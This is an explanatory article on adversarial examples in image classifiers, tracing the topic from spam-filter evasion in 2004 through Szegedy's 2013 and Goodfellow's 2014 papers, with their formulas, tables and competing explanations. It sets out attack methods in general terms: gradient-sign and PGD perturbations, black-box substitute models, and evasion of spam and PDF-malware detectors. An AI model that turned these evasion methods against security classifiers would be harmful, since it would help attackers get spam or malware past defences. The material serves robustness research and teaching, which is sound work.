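# Adversarial examples: why accurate image classifiers fail on inputs very close to ones they get right

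## What an adversarial example is and why it is surprising

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Most are neural networks, which are large formulas with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets the parameters using many labelled pictures. A trained network can label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still mislabel a copy of one of them with changes too small for a person to see.

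An adversarial example is an input made by slightly changing one that a model classifies correctly, so that the model gets the changed input wrong even though its true class is the same. The change is called the perturbation. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), though researchers working on spam filters had met something similar in 2004. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and a strong network of the time labelled the result a gibbon (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014).

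### Pictures as points

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so a 32 by 32 pixel image is a list of 3,072 numbers and a 224 by 224 pixel image is a list of 150,528. Researchers usually rescale each value to between 0 and 1. The numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a single point in a space with one dimension per number. Most points in that space look like television static. Natural images lie in a thin part of it called the data manifold.

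Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST has handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels (784 values), CIFAR-10 has colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

A classifier is a function f that gives every point x a label f(x). A neural network computes a probability for each label and returns the most probable one. The classifier divides the space into regions with different labels, and the surface where the label changes is the decision boundary.

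The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. This is close to zero when y gets nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as the probability of y approaches zero. Training adjusts θ in small steps to reduce the average loss over the labelled pictures.

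There are two common measures of how much a perturbation changes an image. The L2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The two can differ greatly when an image has many values. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 is a change of about 0.03 in L-infinity but about 1.7 in L2, because thousands of small shifts add up.

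The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change an experiment allows. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists the standard budgets as 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. Spreading the L2 budget of 0.5 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only about 2/255.

### Rare errors that lie close by

The cleanest statement of the phenomenon comes from Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Let E, the error set, be all the inputs that a model misclassifies. Two numbers describe it:

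- μ(E), the test error: the probability that an input drawn from the data distribution falls in E.
- d(E), the distance to the nearest error: the average L2 distance from an input drawn from the data distribution to the closest point of E.

Both numbers are small for accurate image models. Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network (the standard type for images) on MNIST, and it had μ(E) = 0.007 and d(E) = 1.3. It misclassified seven digits in a thousand, yet the nearest error to a typical digit was about as far away as a shift of 0.05 in each of the 784 pixels.

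There is no contradiction in this, since the two numbers measure different things. Think of a pavement with hairline cracks through every slab: a dropped pin rarely lands in a crack, but it never lands far from one. Szegedy and colleagues compared the error set to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line and still lie arbitrarily close to every point of it. They offered this only as a possibility. (Gilmer and colleagues later proved, for one artificial data set, that even rare errors must lie near most inputs.)

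Adversarial examples were surprising because computer vision researchers expected a model to be right about pictures very close to its training pictures. Tiny changes do not normally alter what a picture shows, and a model that did well on new pictures had presumably learned this. Researchers thought the hard cases were pictures of the same object that are far apart in pixel space, such as views of a car from different sides.

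Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier's answer should not depend on changes too small for an image to record. Digital images often store 8 bits per value, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a perturbation would be lost if every element were below that size. They also found adversarial examples disappointing because vision researchers had been using distances between a network's internal features to estimate how different two pictures look to a person, yet these pairs of pictures look the same and are classified differently. They compared the trained classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that is convincing on natural data but a façade elsewhere.

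One might suspect that the nearby errors sit on pictures that really are borderline, a dog that could pass for a cat. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) speaks against that. Its authors measured how far apart images of different classes lie in four collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10 among them, and found gaps of three to seven times the usual perturbation budget, apart from a handful of noisy examples. On those pictures, then, some function exists that is both accurate and correct everywhere within the budget. Ordinary training does not find it. (The measurement covers the pictures in the collections, of course, and not every picture that a camera could take.)

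### Searching for nearby errors

Sampling random points around a picture is a poor way to find these errors, so the standard method uses the gradient. During training, the computer calculates how the loss changes with each parameter. Extending that calculation back to the input gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and the attacker uses the sign of each one's rate to decide whether to raise or lower it to increase the loss.

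Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats this step. In the L-infinity form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each round computes

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) ].

Here x(t) is the picture after t rounds, ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the input, and α is a small step size. The projection Π clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit. In practice the attacker also keeps every value between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a picture. The search usually starts at a random point within the budget, and a careful attacker repeats it from several starting points. A variant looks for the smallest perturbation that produces an error, which gives an estimate of d(E) instead of a success rate at a fixed ε.

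A successful search produces an error that anyone can check, but a failed search doesn't prove that there is no error to find. Finding the nearest error exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method is guaranteed to work, and PGD can stop before it reaches an error. Mądry and colleagues attacked the same MNIST network, trained to resist such changes, with increasingly thorough searches at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6% against a single gradient step, 93.2% against forty steps, and 89.3% against a hundred steps from each of twenty random starts.

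Some models also make the search for adversarial examples fail without making fewer errors. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a classifier that reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" is changed to report only "airplane". A tiny change to the picture now leaves the output unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the model still gives every picture the same label as before, so it makes the same errors and the attacker just has less information for finding them.

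Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly at every point within the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) distinguishes attacks, which give an upper bound on robustness, from proofs, which are needed for a lower bound. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper estimate. Published figures have tended to be too high, so *RobustBench* (2020) scores all models with the same set of strong attacks. Even the PGD attack may need thousands of rounds before its estimate is accurate, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025).

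An untargeted search is meant to cause any wrong label, so it raises the loss for the true label. A targeted search, which is harder, is meant to cause a particular wrong label, such as "ostrich", so it lowers the loss for that label.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With full access to the model (the "white-box" case), the attacker can compute gradients directly. In the "black-box" case, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes two ways to attack a model in this case. An attacker who can send pictures to the model can estimate the gradient from its scores, or locate the decision boundary from its labels alone, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, create adversarial examples for it, and use them on the real target. This often works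 because adversarial examples made for one model tend to be misclassified by another, which is called transfer. Transfer is hard to explain if adversarial examples result from the accidents of a single training run.

### What the term leaves out

An ordinary test error is a natural picture that the model gets wrong, found without any search. It belongs to E, like any other error, and it counts against robust accuracy because the change needed is zero. But it is not an adversarial example as defined here, because the definition requires starting from a picture the model gets right.

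Classifiers are surprisingly robust to random noise. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white. The digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations found by search reduced its accuracy to 0%, although they changed each pixel by only about 0.06.

Geometry accounts for much of the gap between adversarial perturbations and random noise. Suppose the decision boundary near a picture is roughly flat and lies at distance r. A perturbation aimed straight at the boundary then needs length r to reach it. A random perturbation in n dimensions has only about 1/√n of its length in that direction, so it must be about √n times as large. That factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 390 for a 224 by 224 picture. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) derived bounds for boundaries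 that do not curve too sharply, and *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) confirmed the square-root scaling for a modern network on ImageNet. This geometry does not explain why r is so small.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, began with random pixels, mutated them, and kept the changes that raised a network's confidence in some label. Within 50 generations they had static that a digit classifier labelled as a particular digit with at least 99.99% confidence. These "fooling images" show that high confidence does not mean an image contains a recognisable object. But they have no true class and no correctly classified original, so they raise a separate question from adversarial examples.

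A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer after someone changes a picture enough to alter its true class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) covers both failures, treating this one as too little sensitivity and the usual kind as too much.

Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", prefers a broader meaning in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). He applies it to any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not the input resembles an original and whether or not it succeeds. This meaning suits security work, where a real attacker seldom has to stay within 8/255 of an original image. The narrower meaning, which requires the input to be close to one the classifier gets right, is more useful for studying causes because that closeness is what needs explaining.

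### Distance and appearance

A weakness of the narrow sense is that a norm is only a rough guide to what people see. Mądry and colleagues point out that with an L-infinity budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested how badly a count of changed pixels can fail as a guide to what people see. They split 399 people into groups and asked them to label images of digits. One group saw 75 plain MNIST digits, another saw versions altered by an attack algorithm, and a third saw versions that a team member had edited by hand, changing as few pixels as possible while trying to mislead both people and the network. The algorithm changed 4.9% of the pixels on average and the human editor 4.5%. People labelled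 the plain digits correctly 95% of the time and the algorithm's versions 97% of the time, but they were right only 3% of the time on the hand-edited versions, because a few strokes had turned them into different digits.

The same happened on CIFAR-10 with the other two norms, less dramatically:

| Pictures shown | Correct, L2 change of 6 | Correct, L-infinity change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 91% |
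| Altered to mislead the network only | 89% | 79% |
| Altered to mislead people too | 57% | 36% |

So two pictures can be close in a norm and still look different. How much this matters depends on the budget. The L2 change in the study was twelve times today's standard of 0.5, and the L-infinity change was about three times today's 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to mislead people at lower thresholds. The result is a good reason to distrust claims made at large budgets, but the errors found at small budgets still need an explanation.

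Closeness in pixel values is also not necessary for two pictures to look the same. Rotating or shifting a small picture slightly changes nearly every pixel value, but the picture looks the same to a person. Sharif and colleagues give the distances for two such cases from earlier work, in which a network labelled an altered picture of a dog as a cat and one of a horse as a truck. In both, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the largest change was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1, and the L2 distance was at least 15.8, about thirty times the standard budget. A model could therefore be correct at every point within 8/255 of a picture and still fail when someone tilts the camera. The best norm-based defences of the time did fail on rotated and shifted pictures.

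## 2004 to 2013: the discovery in spam filters and image networks

The earliest research on misleading trained classifiers concerned email. A statistical spam filter learns from sorted mail how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages, and scores a new message by combining the evidence from its words. A spammer has to keep the sales pitch but can add other words around it. Paul Graham, who did much to popularise such filters, argued in December 2002 that this would fail because the words that count most in a message's favour, such as the names of the recipient's friends, differ for every recipient and a spammer could not know them.

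John Graham-Cumming, the author of a filter called POPFile, tried the attack on himself and described the results at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. Only 0.04% of the messages padded with random words got through, according to Graham-Cumming (2006), *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* He then put a "web bug" in each message, a remote image that alerts the sender when the message has got through, and used the alerts to train a second filter on the padding that had worked. (A BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) called this the "evil" filter.) After sending 10,000 messages to one recipient, he had a small set of words that would get a spam through. An attacker could therefore learn Graham's secret words, even though they were hard to guess. The attack was still impractical, and blocking remote images was enough to stop it.

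Later the same year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated the contest as a mathematical game. Their filter was naive Bayes, the standard choice at the time, which counts each word as a separate piece of evidence. For a message x with features x₁ to xₙ it computes

score(x) = log[P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log[P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

and rejects the message if the score is above a threshold. The spammer pays a cost W(x, x′) for changing x into x′ and wants the cheapest x′ that the filter accepts. Dalvi and colleagues called the solution the "minimum cost camouflage" of x. This is already the search for the nearest error, with a spammer's costs in place of a distance between images.

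In the simplest test, the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. The test collection held 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 of them unaltered and all 481 with the added words. Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms got 408 through. A filter designed to account for the added words missed only 93 and rejected no legitimate mail, but it was given the spammer's exact costs and strategy. When the game was repeated over many rounds with a heavy penalty for rejecting legitimate mail, it did not settle into a stable outcome. The words the spammer added became common in spam and stopped indicating legitimate mail. The spammer then switched to other words, and the original ones began to indicate legitimate mail again.

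Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), objected that no real spammer has perfect knowledge of the filter, and studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer one. Graham-Cumming credits them with showing that adding random words to spam makes a filter slightly better at catching it, while adding words typical of legitimate mail gets it through.

Linear classifiers compare a weighted sum with a threshold, so anyone who knows the weights can add enough negative terms to bring the sum below it. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, early researchers Biggio and Roli describe this weakness as well known before 2010. The remedies of the time spread the weight more evenly over the words, so that a spammer had to change more of them.

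### Following the gradient past a curved boundary

People hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool than linear ones. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. The detector was a support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel, which scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples, so its decision boundary can be curved. Their most aggressive attack worked on 0.025% of the malicious files. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the nonlinear transformation inside the classifier was too hard to invert.

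Biggio and Roli give a duller reason: the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. An attacker doesn't need to invert anything, because the gradient already gives the direction in which the score falls fastest. Šrndić and Laskov then joined the team that showed this, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. If g(x) is the classifier's score, positive for "malicious", the attack starts from a malicious input x⁰ and solves

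minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

by gradient descent, with d a distance and d_max the budget. It doesn't stop at the boundary, since a slight adjustment of the threshold would then catch the attack, but goes on towards a confident wrong answer.

Gradient descent can also move into parts of the input space with no training examples. Training doesn't constrain the score there, so the search may get stuck at a point that the classifier still classifies as malicious. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term, with weight λ, that pulls the search towards known legitimate examples.

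They tested the method on PDF files, represented as counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing content tends to break the file. Between 5 and 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. The RBF version took somewhat more. A small neural network seemed much more robust than either, largely because its score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so for many files the search had no gradient to follow. The extra term gave the search a direction and raised the evasion rate.

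The attack also worked nearly as well without access to the target. Biggio and colleagues trained a stand-in classifier on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target had learned from, and used the changes that fooled the stand-in to evade the target. They labelled the 100 files with the target's own answers, but the true labels gave similar results. Biggio and Roli call this the first experiment to show transfer, in the limited case of one learning algorithm trained on different data.

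A 2013 experiment also attacked a digit classifier, a linear SVM trained on 100 MNIST images to tell a 3 from a 7. The attack altered a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7, although the result barely resembled a 7. It could change the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, or about 6 of the 255 levels per pixel if spread evenly. Biggio and Roli later described the altered digits as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms, but the 2013 experiment used a linear one.

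By late 2013 it was clear that an attacker could evade both linear and nonlinear classifiers, sometimes by developing the attack on a substitute model. Most of these classifiers were security systems, where attackers had an obvious motive and did not need to hide their changes from people. Nobody had published evidence that the large networks then becoming dominant in computer vision would fail on an ordinary photograph after a change too small to see.

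### The search for the nearest wrong answer

Christian Szegedy of Google had seen adversarial examples in 2011. He said in an interview with Scale AI that he set the examples aside for almost two years out of laziness, and that he and his manager had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". Wojciech Zaremba then suggested a joint paper on odd properties of networks. Other contributors dropped out, and most of what remained was about adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues posted the paper on 21 December 2013.

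According to Biggio and Roli, the team originally wanted to see what networks had learned, not to evade them, and looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. They expected visible changes to the background or to the shape of the object, but the changes were almost invisible.

The assumption at stake was local smoothness. For a training image x there should be some small radius ε such that the network gives a high probability to the correct class of x + r whenever the perturbation r is shorter than ε. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues took an image x with m pixel values and a wrong label l, and posed the problem

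minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

In words: find the shortest perturbation that gets the label l and leaves a valid picture. The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward for a computer because it is either true or false, with no slope to show whether a failed attempt was close. They replaced it with the loss for the label l, which does have a slope:

minimise c·|r| + L(θ, x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

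The constant c sets the penalty for a large perturbation. The perturbation stays too small to change the label if c is too high, while a value that is too low changes the label with a larger perturbation than necessary. A search therefore tries different values of c and, for each one, solves the minimization problem with box-constrained L-BFGS. This method uses the most recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves, which allows better steps than the gradient alone, and it keeps every pixel value within its limits.

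For a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), this procedure would find the shortest possible perturbation. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the search may miss a shorter perturbation, and the reported distances are upper estimates of the minimum.

### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues reported the size of a perturbation as its "distortion", the root-mean-square change per value, √(Σrᵢ²/n), which is the L2 norm divided by √n. On AlexNet, the convolutional network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 of the pixel range, or about 1.7 grey levels out of 255. The network labelled every altered picture in their figure "ostrich", and they stressed that they had picked the examples at random. They also made a car detector miss cars. The detector was built on a network with about a billion parameters that had learned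 from some ten million unlabelled YouTube images. On every network they studied, the search succeeded for every image they tried.

The detailed measurements used six small models trained on MNIST. Three were linear classifiers, in which each digit's score is a weighted sum of the pixels. They differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two were networks with two hidden layers. The last was an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its input, with a linear classifier on top. The table shows how much distortion was needed to make each model misclassify every training digit, and compares this with the effect of random Gaussian noise.

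| Model | Error on unaltered training digits | Average distortion for 100% error | Error with random noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% |
| Linear, moderate weight decay | 10% | 0.1 | 10.1% |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 21.2% | 0.14 | 18.3% |
| Network, two layers of 100 units | 0% | 0.058 | 0% |
| Network, two layers of 200 units | 0% | 0.065 | 0% |
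| Autoencoder, 400 units | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% |

The network with two layers of 100 units is the clearest example. An adversarial distortion of 0.058 made it misclassify every digit, while random noise nearly twice as large caused no errors. For a 784-pixel digit, 0.058 is an L2 distance of about 1.6, close to the 1.3 that Gilmer and colleagues later measured on a different MNIST network.

The linear classifiers in the table have no hidden layers and separate classes with flat planes, so neither depth nor a tangled boundary can explain their vulnerability. Stronger weight decay raised the distortion needed to fool them but also made them less accurate. The linear model that was hardest to fool misclassified about a fifth of the unaltered digits.

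### The same perturbation on another network

To measure transfer, Szegedy and colleagues first fed each model's altered digits to the other five. The results were uneven, and some of the error rates only make sense next to the model's error on unaltered digits. The extreme linear model, for example, misclassified 21.1% of the digits altered to fool the network with two layers of 100 units, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered digits.

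The digits made for the moderate linear model allow a better comparison with random noise, because their average distortion was the same size, 0.1. The 100-unit network misclassified 35.9% of these digits and the 200-unit network 27.3%, but neither misclassified any digits with random noise of that size. The autoencoder was the most resistant to the linear model's digits, misclassifying 9.8%. Examples transferred less often between the 100-unit and 200-unit networks. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for the larger one, and the larger network misclassified 6.6% of those made for the smaller.

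All these models had learned from the same digits, so they might have picked up the same accidental patterns. To control for this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves with no image in common. Networks A and B learned from one half and network C from the other. A and C each had two layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456 units. Each network got about 2% of the ordinary test digits wrong. The researchers then altered the test digits to fool one network and gave them to all three.

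| Change to the test digits | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A, distortion 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B, distortion 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C, distortion 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, amplified to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, amplified to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, amplified to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
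| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the minimum size, the examples made for A fooled C only 5.9% of the time, a weak effect, though above the 2.4% for random noise. Enlarging the perturbations to 0.1 without changing their direction raised the figure to 43%, while noise of that size stayed at 2.7%. This suggests that a minimal perturbation stops just past A's decision boundary, and that C's boundary lies in roughly the same direction but a little further out.

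Overfitting does not easily explain this. A network overfits when it fits accidents of its training images that don't hold for new ones. A and C had no training images in common, so errors that came from such accidents should mostly have differed between them, and A's examples should have caused C to make about as many errors as noise did. The low test error is also evidence against overfitting. Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), written for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon, argue that the networks "aren't over-fitting in any obvious sense", since they do well on new images from the same source.

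The transfer of adversarial examples between networks did not show what caused their shared weakness. The two halves of the training data came from one collection, and networks A and C had the same design and training method, so the weakness could come from the data, the design or the training. The evidence also came only from small, non-convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST). Szegedy and colleagues had no MNIST results for convolutional networks, and only expected them to behave similarly, based on a first look at AlexNet.

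Shalizi also thought someone should try the same attack on a support vector machine, which Biggio and colleagues had done the year before. Security and vision researchers were evidently not reading much of each other's work.

### Training on the errors

Because the errors did not seem to be peculiar to one network, Szegedy and colleagues tried adding adversarial examples to the training data. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it with the ordinary digits. A network with two layers of 100 units trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone and about 1.3% using careful dropout, which switches off random units during training.

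Retraining helped only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer and used those to train the layers above, a detail they called essential. Perturbing the hidden layers seemed more useful than perturbing the picture itself. The improvement was in ordinary test error, which doesn't show whether the retrained network had fewer errors near each digit or had them in different places. Shalizi suspected that retraining might just be moving them around.

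### How far each layer can stretch a difference

The other line of attack was to ask how a tiny change in the input can become a large change in the output. A network is a chain of layers, so one can ask how much each layer is able to magnify a difference. Layer k has a Lipschitz constant Lₖ if, for all inputs x and all changes r,

‖φₖ(x + r) − φₖ(x)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖,

where φₖ is the function that the layer computes. The constant is a cap on stretching: two inputs at distance 1 come out at most Lₖ apart. In a chain the caps multiply, so the whole network can't stretch a difference by more than L = L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

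Most layers in AlexNet multiply their input by a matrix W, add a constant, and set negative results to zero. Adding a constant leaves differences alone and zeroing negatives can't enlarge them, so W does all the stretching. The most that W can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, which a computer can calculate from the trained weights without looking at a single picture. For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues got these bounds:

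| Layer | Upper bound on stretching |
|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 |

Every number is above 1, including the first layer's, so magnification can begin there. The product of all the numbers is roughly 800,000.

A small product would have proved that there are no adversarial examples within a meaningful distance of an image, which a failed search cannot prove. Suppose the winning label's score exceeds the runner-up's by a margin M. A perturbation of length ‖r‖ can change the difference between two scores by at most √2·L·‖r‖, so no perturbation shorter than M/(√2·L) can change the label. With L at 800,000 and a margin of 10, the guarantee covers a distance of about 0.00001, which is too small to be useful.

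A large product describes only a worst case, in which the direction that each layer stretches most comes out as exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, through all eight layers. Real perturbations may never achieve this. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that large bounds don't imply that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds guarantee that they cannot appear. They proposed penalising the bounds during training but did not report trying it.

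Shalizi found the Lipschitz account unpersuasive because the constant describes the whole input space, while the puzzle is about what happens near particular pictures. The account also doesn't explain why adversarial examples made for one network fool others, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged. Two networks could both greatly magnify small differences and still be vulnerable to changes in unrelated directions.

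### Pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" in the input space, which an optimiser can find but random sampling almost never does. This would explain how a network could be accurate on new pictures and still make errors on inputs very close to them. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which make up a negligible share of the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it.

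The comparison can't be literally true of these networks. Their scores vary continuously with the input, so if the correct label scores clearly higher than the others for a picture, it also scores highest for every input within some small distance of that picture. The pockets of error could at most lie a short distance from nearly every picture, which would still leave unexplained why that distance is so short.

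The linear classifiers are a bigger problem for the idea of pockets. Each of their classes fills a single flat-sided region with no pockets, yet the same search fooled them with distortions similar in size to those that fooled the networks. Some images made to fool the linear models also fooled the networks, which would be odd if the networks failed because of pockets and the linear models failed for some other reason.

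Shalizi's notes contain two other guesses. One is that training rewards a network for being right on the training pictures, which have wide gaps around them, so perhaps nothing in training makes the network smooth in those gaps, and it is doing what it was trained to do. The other came from David Choi, who was in the audience and wondered whether high dimension alone could explain the failures. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so most points in a class's region might be near a boundary whichever classifier is used.

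Szegedy and colleagues offered their explanation tentatively. They wrote that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur, and left the question to future research. Within a year, Goodfellow and colleagues, a team that included Szegedy, had replaced the explanation based on pockets with one that started from the linear case.

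## 2014 to 2017: the linear explanation, its rivals and why the cause stayed unsettled

Early explanations attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks have adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear classifiers, and that even a linear classifier can have them if its input has enough dimensions.

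### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies every input value by a weight and adds the products. If w is the list of n weights, x the picture and η the perturbation, the score of the altered picture is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

The perturbation therefore shifts the score by w·η, whatever the picture shows. Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most ε and wants the largest possible shift. Where a weight is positive, the attacker raises the value by ε, and where it is negative, the attacker lowers the value by ε. This perturbation is η = ε·sign(w). Every term of the sum is now positive, and the total shift is

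w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε has nothing to do with the number of pixels, but the shift grows in proportion to n.

A 224 by 224 colour picture has n = 150,528 values. If the weights have size m = 0.01 and each value can change by up to ε = 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the score can shift by εmn, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, that shift turns 95% confidence in the right class into 95% confidence in the wrong one. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 1/255, most of the terms cancel and the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.015. The aimed perturbation therefore shifts the score √n times as much, or about 388 times.

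Goodfellow and colleagues described this as "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in a picture. The classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights, even when the picture contains much stronger patterns.

### One step along the gradient

Networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The common ReLU unit passes on a positive weighted sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A maxout unit takes the largest of several weighted sums. If the loss is close to linear around a picture x, then

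L(θ, x + η, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓL(θ, x, y).

This has the same form as the linear score, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the same reasoning gives the best perturbation within the budget:

η = ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda image that the classifier labelled a gibbon. It needs only one gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 search solved a series of optimisation problems. Projected gradient descent (PGD) later took several smaller steps of the same kind. For a linear classifier with two classes, the method finds the exact worst-case perturbation within the size limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a softmax classifier, which is a linear classifier for several classes, and on two maxout networks.

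| Model and data | Budget ε | Error on altered pictures | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST budget is large, at a quarter of the range from black to white, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them easily. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it doesn't translate directly into grey levels.

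Goodfellow's team counted the success of an attack that needed so little computation as evidence for linearity. It is fairly weak evidence, since a step that large could cross a curved boundary too. They got stronger evidence by moving a handwritten 4 steadily along its fast gradient direction and recording the network's score for each of the ten digits. The scores followed straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. If the errors lay in tiny pockets, the label should have switched back and forth between right and wrong.

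They also tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is far from linear. It scores a picture by how close it is to a stored pattern, so its confidence drops as the picture moves away from that pattern. The network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. This kind of network is too simple to be very accurate. The team tried to train deeper versions, but every one that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack made many errors on its own training data. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to fool with small changes to the input.

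### Why other models make the same mistake

On the linear account, any perturbation that is large enough and points broadly along the gradient will fool a model, so an example made for one model should also fool another with a similar gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that separately trained networks have similar gradients because they all resemble the linear classifier for the same task, and that this classifier learns much the same weights whichever part of the data it is trained on. This would explain why examples transferred even between the 2013 networks that had no training images in common.

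The linear explanation would also explain why two models that misclassify the same adversarial example often choose the same wrong label. Goodfellow et al. tested this by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and showing them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the maxout network's label on 84.6% of the examples that it and the maxout network both got wrong. For the RBF network, the corresponding figure was 54.3%.

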